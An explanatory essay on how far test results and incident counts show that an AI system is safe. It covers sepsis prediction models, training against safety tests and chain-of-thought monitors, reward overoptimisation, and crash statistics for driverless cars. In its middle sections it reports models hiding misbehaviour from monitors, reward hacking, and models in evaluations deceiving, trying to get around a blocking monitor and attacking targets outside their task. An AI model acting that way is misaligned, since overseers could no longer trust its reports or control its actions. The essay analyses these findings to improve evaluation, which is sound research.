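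Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

An early outside check looked fairly good. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had a co-author from Epic, reported an AUC of 0.73 over 8,206 hospital stays in Colorado. But the team identified sepsis from billing codes, and found that the score typically did not reach the alert threshold until seven hours after staff had drawn blood for the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis.

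Two years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published the study that made the model notorious, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They examined 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They defined sepsis mainly by clinical criteria, and 2,552 stays, or 7%, met the definition. The AUC was 0.63 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.64), so chance cannot explain the gap from Epic's figures. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, about 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of those involved sepsis.

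Karandeep Singh, who led the work, explained the gap in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had taken its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined and timed sepsis differently. Epic's figure could therefore be correct under its own definition and still be of little use at the bedside.

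Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich reports, calling the researchers' configuration "hypothetical". It said they had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag as many potential cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. This is a reasonable objection to the number of false alarms, but not to the AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. A higher threshold would also have missed even more cases.

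Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That is a real benefit if staff act on the alerts, but there was one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study that scored the model on 77,000 adults and tested how the timing of predictions affected the results. With predictions from the whole stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% with only those from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model was relying on tests and treatments that doctors had ordered because they already thought the patient might have sepsis. Counting the late predictions raised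 the model's score, even though doctors no longer needed those warnings.

### The second version of the sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, an Epic spokesperson said that hospitals using it had seen more timely alerts and fewer false positives. For several years, hospitals had little outside evidence to judge the developer's claim.

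The new version uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using data recorded after each had trained and installed it. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. When the team counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

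In this case, independent evidence confirmed that the new model was better, but it also revealed problems that the AUC does not show. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The threshold needed to do this varied from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a setting that works in one place may fail elsewhere. The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases.

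The model was live during this study, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which were part of the researchers' definition of sepsis. A patient could then meet that definition partly because of an alert, and the prediction would be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed noticeably after the switch.

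Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the model's scores from clinicians. They trained the model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on 198,494 encounters from 2024. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under one designed for public health surveillance. The results changed little when the team counted only predictions made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. But when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell to 0.75.

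Test results also depend on whether a model is scored per patient or per prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that many researchers evaluate such models per patient, whereas a nurse on the ward sees one score at a time. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each prediction by whether sepsis began within the next four hours, the AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 per patient. A hospital may care more about the per-patient result when putting patients on a watch list, and more about the four-hour result when deciding whom to treat now.

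These figures measure prediction, but hospitals buy the model to save lives. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting that the model does so. In that study, the odds of death among patients with sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on the original version. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and the alerts may have led staff to record milder cases, which would have lowered the death rate among recorded cases even if the alerts had saved nobody.

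## What happens when the test becomes part of the training?

A test can lose its independence by accident, when its questions leak, or gradually, as developers respond to its scores. Developers can also put a test into training on purpose. When a model fails a safety test, they can train it further and reward it for passing, much as OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for low sycophancy scores. Or they can keep the test out of training, discard the failed model and build another. Either approach may produce a model that passes, but the pass can be much better evidence of safety if the test was kept out of training.

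### Rejecting failures or penalising them

The researcher Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference in 2025 with a hypothetical example. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from 2026, takes it up in a wider debate about what to train on. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

In the example, a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend. One idea in ten works. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned models pass. Suppose the developer tries 100 ideas and uses the test only on finished models.

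1. Ten of the models are aligned, and nine of those pass.
2. Ninety are misaligned, and nine of those pass too.
3. Nine of the 18 models that pass are aligned, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The chance is the same if the developer tries ideas in random order and stops at the first pass. Since 18% of models pass, this takes between five and six attempts on average.

The developer could instead penalise failure during training. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to circumvent, so that a small change to the parameters can turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes. Training consists of small changes that reduce the penalty. The 81 misaligned models that would have failed may therefore learn to pass while staying misaligned, and the one aligned model that would have failed learns to pass as well. If so, all 100 models pass but only ten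 are aligned, so the chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10%.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, covers both cases:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

With rejection, the odds are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even. Once every model passes, the ratio in brackets is 1, so the odds stay at 1/9.

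The 50% follows from the assumptions by arithmetic. The 10% is a judgement about how training would respond to the penalty, and MacDermott presents it as likely rather than proven. The penalty might also make some models aligned, which would raise the figure.

MacDermott argues that a developer who detects misalignment can reject the model, rather than having to choose between halting AI development and training against the detector. The value of rejection depends on how many ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass the test. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, so a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The example also assumes that the developer has the resources for enough retries and that each idea succeeds or fails independently of the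 others.

### Goodhart's law and reward overoptimisation

The general problem is older than machine learning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They describe statistical overfitting to a test set as a special case of the law, where the measure is the score on a limited set of examples.

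Developers often train chatbots to maximise the score of a reward model, which is itself trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Checking the results against human judgement is expensive, so researchers at OpenAI used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers for a proxy's score and used the gold score only to check whether the answers had improved.

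Gao and colleagues tried two methods. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning uses the proxy score to update the model itself. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this overoptimisation.

They fitted a formula to the gold score for each method:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

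reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold reward. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's pattern of answers has moved from where it started. The constants α and β, which differ between the methods, set the size of the early gain and the strength of the later decline. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

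In best-of-n with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at a gain of 1.0 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to about 0.66, even though the proxy's score for the chosen answer is higher than ever. Gao and colleagues chose the formula itself using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then passed a demanding test by accurately predicting the results for up to 60,000.

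Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike any the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. Random error in the proxy does not explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality still rises.

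Larger proxies and more preference data reduced the problem. The experiment could not measure the gap between the labels people give and what they really want, because the gold model was the standard of quality.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from. More comparisons therefore allow more optimisation before the gold score falls, but going from 600 to 300,000 raises that square root by only about 40%.

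A flawed proxy does not always produce a rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy does no harm if it overrates every answer by the same amount, because it still ranks the answers correctly. The damage comes from errors that favour the kind of answer optimisation is pushing towards.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern in newer models. They trained the open model Qwen3-8B on medical questions. A weaker judge model scored its answers against a rubric, a list of criteria such as "well-organized", and that score was the reward. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one graded answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's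 score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

A fixed bias in either judge could not explain why the two curves diverged, because it would shift that judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount. The stronger judge might still have made different mistakes as the answers changed. Yang and colleagues therefore examined which criteria the training judge had wrongly marked as met, and how the model's writing had changed. Both analyses pointed to template-like shortcuts.

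*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more drastic case in legal reasoning. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and only four went from wrong to right. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

Developers can slow overoptimisation. Yang and colleagues removed a random share of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so the model could not rely on satisfying any one of them. The science model then finished at about 53% instead of 46%, still well below its peak of almost 70%. Developers can also retrain the reward model regularly on fresh human feedback. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward. Going from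 one round to two would then help as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that the benefit shrinks with each round.

### Which measures to train on

If developers kept every safety measure out of training, they would have nothing to train on, because they cannot observe alignment directly and can only reward proxies for it, such as answers that look good to a human or AI judge. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that since all training uses proxies, we need experiments to find out whether a particular one is safe to train on.

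The essay favours training on some proxies, perhaps many, and reserving others for evaluation, but it also describes stricter views. Zvi Mowshowitz would train on a model's final output but never on the techniques people use to analyse how the model produced it, because they rely on those techniques to detect misbehaviour. John Wentworth objects even to training on people's ratings of outputs, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find. In experiments where researchers trained models against monitors, some models became more honest and others learned to hide their misbehaviour.

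Training on a test can change both the share of models that are aligned and how strongly a pass indicates alignment, and Bayes' rule accounts for both. In MacDermott's main example, rejecting the models that fail leaves a 50% chance that a model that passes is aligned. If training on the test made every model pass, it would have to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to above 50% to beat rejection. In the example with a weak test, it would only have to raise the share from 1% to above 2%. A developer therefore gives up little by training on a weak test but a lot by training on a strong one.

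Early in training, a model may be too weak to cheat on a test that it could easily cheat on later. Rewarding good behaviour on the test at that stage might shape the model's values before it learns to fake them. If so, the test would be more useful then than if it were saved for the end. This is plausible, but passing the same test at the end of training would not show that the early rewards had worked.

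Reserving a test is also expensive. In the main example, the first model has an 82% chance of failing. A developer who can pay for only one training run would probably have nothing to release, and might be tempted to release the failed model anyway. Training on the test is commercially attractive because it makes a pass much more likely, but that also makes the pass weaker evidence.

Replying to Nanda, Bronson Schoen argued that the priority is to keep at least one reliable detector out of training. A developer who trains only on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning or its internal activity. If the developer also trains on internal activity and the bad behaviour disappears, the model may have learned to hide it from checks of that activity. Schoen also expects companies to adopt any useful training method unless someone proves that it leads to hiding, when the companies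 should have to prove that it doesn't.

Nanda answered that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and losing one need not mean losing them all. One way is to use a probe, a small classifier that detects a property such as deception from a model's internal activity. Nanda expects that developers could train a model against a fixed probe and then build a new probe to evaluate the finished model. Rebuilding the probe regularly during training would probably make the training more effective, but it might also leave no signal for a new probe to detect.

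When a model fails a reserved test, its developers have to decide what to change. The essay suggests looking for the cause, such as a flaw in a training task that let the model earn reward by cheating. Developers could also describe the misbehaviour in general terms and train on a principle that rules it out. Both approaches seem less likely to teach the model to hide its misbehaviour than penalising it each time the detector catches it. However, both still pass some information from the test into the next model.

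### How a reserved test wears out

Rejecting models and trying again until one passes weakens a test, even if no model trains on it. Suppose none of the developer's ideas work, so every model is misaligned, and each has a 10% chance of passing. After 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one has passed.

MacDermott's example assumes that ideas succeed independently at a known rate of 10%, so ten failures in a row don't change the odds for the next idea. In reality the ideas come from people with similar training and assumptions, and many may fail for the same reason. Suppose the developer thinks it equally likely that 19% of ideas work or that only 1% do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, it has the same 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first ten models fail and the eleventh passes, its chance of being aligned is only about 25%, because the ten failures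 are evidence that alignment is harder than the developer hoped.

The developer MacDermott describes also picks ideas at random and stops as soon as one passes, whereas real developers use earlier scores to choose their next idea, as they do when they reuse a held-out set. MacDermott acknowledges this but argues that it usually does much less damage than a training program that optimises the score directly, which fits the mild results from ImageNet and Kaggle.

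Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give an upper limit on the expected amount by which judges overrate the winner when a developer picks the best of K candidates by the judges' average score. Leaving aside any constant bias, the limit is √(2v ln K), where v measures the spread of the error in the average score. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 raises the limit by 73%. The formula assumes that large errors are rare, and if the search reacts to earlier scores, they must stay rare at every step.

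In September 2026, OpenAI rejected a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results on such tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, deceived more than earlier models and was more inclined to exceed the limits of its task. A company can therefore act on a failed test without training the failure away. What OpenAI can learn about a later model from the same tests depends on how much it used the results to build that model.

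A fresh test helps only if its errors differ from those of the tests used in training. Suppose a developer trains 100 models until they all pass test A, but only ten are aligned. The developer then applies a reserved test B. If B passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, a model that passes both tests has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if B misses many of the same failures as A, misaligned models that learned to pass A will often pass B too. If 60% of them pass B, the chance falls to about 14%.

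Adding more judges has the same limitation. Afrin and Shihab show that if J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal, Agarwal et al., 2023) had already found that combining reward models reduces gaming but does not eliminate it, because all the models share some errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error they all share, so finding it requires an outside measure of quality.

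OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how a company can try to keep its tests separate from training. OpenAI tested the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker model that had produced no training data. OpenAI also built some alignment tests after training had finished. In one of them, a second model blocks an unsafe command, and the test checks whether the first model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

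In another test, the models faced extremely hard hacking exercises, with a vulnerable service planted outside the assigned target. At the same setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of runs, while Astra left it alone. OpenAI had not created training tasks to match this test, but it had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The result is evidence that this training carried over to a new situation, but OpenAI warns that it does not show Astra would respect every limit elsewhere. OpenAI also treats a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded.

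An outside test found similar failures. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. The institute is still investigating whether Astra behaved this way partly because it suspected a simulation.

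## What does a falling number of incidents show?

Tests before release cover only the situations that somebody thought to include. Once a system is in service, real use supplies the cases, and the developer can count the failures. A falling count is a common argument that retraining has worked, but the count depends on more than the system:

recorded incidents ≈ exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents recorded

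Exposure is the amount of use, such as miles driven or conversations held. Only the incident rate reflects how well the system works, and even that rate depends on where people use the system and how much humans help it.

### Why a count can fall on its own

Driverless taxis provide some of the best public data. Los Angeles crashes involving Waymo, the largest US operator, tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell, according to Enrico (2026) in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*.

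Lower exposure can reduce the number of incidents without any improvement in the software. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo issued a recall after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. The company had no final fix, so it kept the cars off freeways. This protects people and should reduce the number of such incidents to zero, but it doesn't make the software any better at recognising a closed lane.

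A count of incidents is very weak evidence about safety without a figure for exposure, such as miles driven. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. It counted crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, and found 89 involving Waymo vehicles and, for its competitors, 50 involving Cruise and 10 involving Zoox. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the companies can work out which had the most crashes per mile.

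Changes in reporting rules can also change the number of recorded incidents. Until federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Relaxing such a rule can reduce the number of reports even if the cars drive exactly as before. The count also depends on how incidents are detected. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, explains that reports of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses came mainly from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras. A city without cameras might record few violations because most would go undetected.

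Location affects the true incident rate. Waymo's published rate of crashes with a reported injury is 0.86 per million miles in Los Angeles and 0.56 in Phoenix. If the company moved ten million miles of driving from Los Angeles to Phoenix without changing its software, the expected number of such crashes on those miles would fall from 8.6 to 5.6.

Human backup can lower the rate as well. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman describes today's driverless taxis as a hybrid, in which a computer does most of the driving and remote staff help when its confidence is low. A company that hires more remote staff, or sets its cars to request help sooner, may have fewer incidents even if the model hasn't improved. The service is then safer, but it may not stay that way if a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once and there are too few staff to respond.

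### Twelve incidents, then six

Suppose a developer keeps exposure, reporting, location and human help the same before and after retraining, and incidents fall from 12 to 6. The rate appears to have halved, but chance could also explain the drop.

If the true rate did not change, each of the 18 incidents was equally likely to happen in either period. Six or fewer would then fall in the second period about 12% of the time (31,180 of 262,144 possible arrangements). The 95% range for the change in the rate runs from a fall of about 85% to a rise of about 44%. With 120 incidents followed by 60, the same calculation gives a probability below one in 100,000.

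The 12% also assumes that the developer chose the two periods without looking at the results. But developers tend to retrain after a bad spell, and a bad spell is partly bad luck. Suppose a company expects nine incidents a year in each of ten cities. By chance alone, the worst city will have about 14. If the company retrains the model for that city and the retraining does nothing, it should still expect nine incidents there the next year, which looks like an improvement of more than a third. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing that city with similar cities that did not get the new model would help to reveal it.

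### What a record of no failures can show

Sometimes the count falls to zero. The rule of three gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record.

1. Let p be the chance of failure in each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would be rarer still.
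3. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A thousand trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million trials if one failure occurs.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, it would have to drive 275 million miles without a death:

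3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number, which would take the same fleet 400 years. More common harms are easier to study. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would show that a car does no worse. The report concluded that test driving alone could not establish before release that self-driving cars are safe.

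Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, had reached a similar conclusion about software in general. They asked how long a program that has already run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to continue. For an observer who knows nothing else about the program, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

R = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another ten hours without one is 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. Testing therefore supports confident predictions only over periods much shorter than the test.

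One requirement for passenger aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system needs a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years, to have an even chance of running another billion hours without failure.

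An observer who has other good reasons to trust the program, such as a simple design with a long history, can start with more confidence in it, but the test then adds little. In one of the paper's examples, the program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and the developer can test it for only 1,000. The observer would essentially have to believe that the program met this requirement before the test began.

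The same point answers the objection that Kalra and Paddock considered only a car's mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, a researcher describes reworking their problem with colleagues. Since nobody would build such a car without taking precautions, the group asked how much the driving adds to the confidence a developer could justify beforehand. They consider this more realistic, but strong claims were still hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on that initial confidence.

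### Objections to "fly-fix-fly"

These calculations assume that the system stays the same throughout. Most developers instead operate it, fix whatever goes wrong and operate it again, a cycle engineers call "fly-fix-fly". Koopman, Kane and Black argued in 2019 that this cycle does not show that a system is safe.

Part of their case is that every patch changes the system. A developer therefore cannot simply add experience from before the last safety-relevant change to the total. The patch may also introduce a new fault. If operating experience is the only evidence that there is no new fault, the developer has to restart the count of failure-free miles after every fix. A fleet that covers five million miles a week would then need 55 weeks without an update to reach Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

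Littlewood and Strigini had raised the same problem. A fix that does nothing is easy to include in a statistical model, but a fix that creates a new fault is much harder to include because there is no limit to how much worse it could make the system. They saw no way to become confident in a fix except to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

Koopman, Kane and Black also object to developers removing each failure from the record once there is a patch or an explanation for it, because then no number of failures can count against the system. If a car fails five times in ten million miles, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.05 per million miles. If the developer declares all five failures fixed and removes them from the record, the bound drops to 0.3 without any further driving to test the fixes.

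Discounting a failure would be more reasonable if the developer had found and removed its root cause, but that is difficult to show when the fix is retraining. With ordinary software, an engineer can often point to the faulty line of code and explain why the new one is correct. After retraining, the developer has a different set of parameters and usually no comparable explanation. Koopman adds in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining may not remove the bad behaviour, as happened when Waymo tried to teach its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that this is a particular problem for end-to-end systems, which are trained as a whole instead of combining separately engineered parts.

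Even perfect fixes may achieve little if a large share of the risk comes from a huge number of rare situations (a heavy tail). The two imaginary cars below both start with one failure every 10,000 miles.

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of faults | 10 | 10,000 |
| How often each fault causes a failure | Once in 100,000 miles | Once in 100 million miles |
| Faults found and fixed in the first million miles | Almost certainly all 10 | About 100 |
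| Fall in the failure rate | Almost 100% | About 1% |

The developer of car B will fix about 100 real problems that may never recur, and the car will be almost as dangerous as before. Koopman believes real driving is closer to car B's case. Many of the rare situations are unusual combinations of ordinary things. For example, a stop sign held by a construction worker requires different behaviour from a stop sign on a fixed pole with a pedestrian leaning on it.

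Waiting for failures also takes too long if many dangerous faults show up, on average, less than once in the whole period of operation, so the developer cannot rely on it to find them.

### The case for learning from failures

Fixing failures as they appear does make many systems more reliable, and engineers have a mathematical theory of the process. Software reliability growth models use the times between past failures to estimate how reliable a program is now and how fast it is improving. The simplest assume that the program starts with a finite number of faults, that each failure leads to a fix which removes one fault and adds none, and that testing resembles real use. After a running time t, the expected failure rate is then

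λ(t) = φ₁e^(−φ₁t) + φ₂e^(−φ₂t) + … + φₙe^(−φₙt)

Here φ₁ is how often the first fault causes a failure while it is present, and e^(−φ₁t) is the chance that it has not yet appeared and is therefore still there. Faults that cause frequent failures disappear quickly, while the rare ones remain, so progress slows. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with failure data from a command and control system:

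| Failures so far | Total running time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Running time ÷ mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

From the 40th failure to the 130th, the program became three to four times as reliable, but total running time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

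Littlewood and Strigini nevertheless regard these models as the most mature way to assess software reliability. Engineers can apply several models to the same program and learn which to trust by comparing their past predictions with what happened. The predictions are often accurate, but only for fairly modest reliability targets and for the environment in which the failures occurred. However, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predictions from development data, such as the rate at which engineers find defects, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

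Growth models are harder to apply to a trained system because retraining can change its responses in many situations at once. This casts doubt on the assumption that a fix removes one fault and leaves everything else alone. Some growth models instead average over short-term setbacks and estimate the long-term trend. A steady fall in incident rates through dozens of updates is evidence that the developer's process usually improves the system. It is weaker evidence about the latest update, which could be one of the setbacks.

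Gradual deployment has a sound statistical basis too. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system that has run for a million miles without failure has a 50% chance of running another million without failure, but a 91% chance of running another 100,000. A developer who expands deployment in small steps therefore risks less at each step and learns from the failures that occur. The 91% figure applies only if the system and its operating conditions stay the same between steps.

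Supporters also argue that delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites modelling by RAND in which releasing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument is strong if the cars really are safer, so it depends on good evidence that they are. A reader replying to Koopman's post on the school bus investigation asked whether it would be worth accepting cars that are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths overall. Statistics can help answer this but cannot settle it, because it is a question about how much risk is tolerable.

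Koopman accepts that fixing problems as they appeared may have been enough when fleets were small, and notes that early aviation worked the same way. But aviation reached its present level of safety by looking for hazards in advance, following safety standards and using independent checks, not by waiting for planes to crash.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's published data are probably the best example of what incident rates can show. In September 2026, Waymo (2026) announced results for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven without a human at the wheel up to the end of June in the Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta areas. The company compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most.

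| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. The figures imply about three crashes with a serious injury or death, while human drivers would have had about 58. A count of three could plausibly come from a true average as high as 8.8, but even that would be 85% below the human figure.

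Waymo has an obvious interest in the outcome, but it must report these crashes to the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the analysis. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, when the total was 56.7 million miles.

The IIHS study is a more independent check. It covered about 50 million driverless miles, and IIHS decided for itself which crashes a person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS found an 81% reduction in crashes with injuries, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample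 was small.

Some doubts about the comparison don't matter much. Waymo raises the injury rate for human drivers because about a third of their injury crashes never reach the police. That correction is uncertain, but without it the reduction would still be roughly 74%. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. However, Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Since airbag crashes fell by the same 82%, empty cars are unlikely to explain much of the difference.

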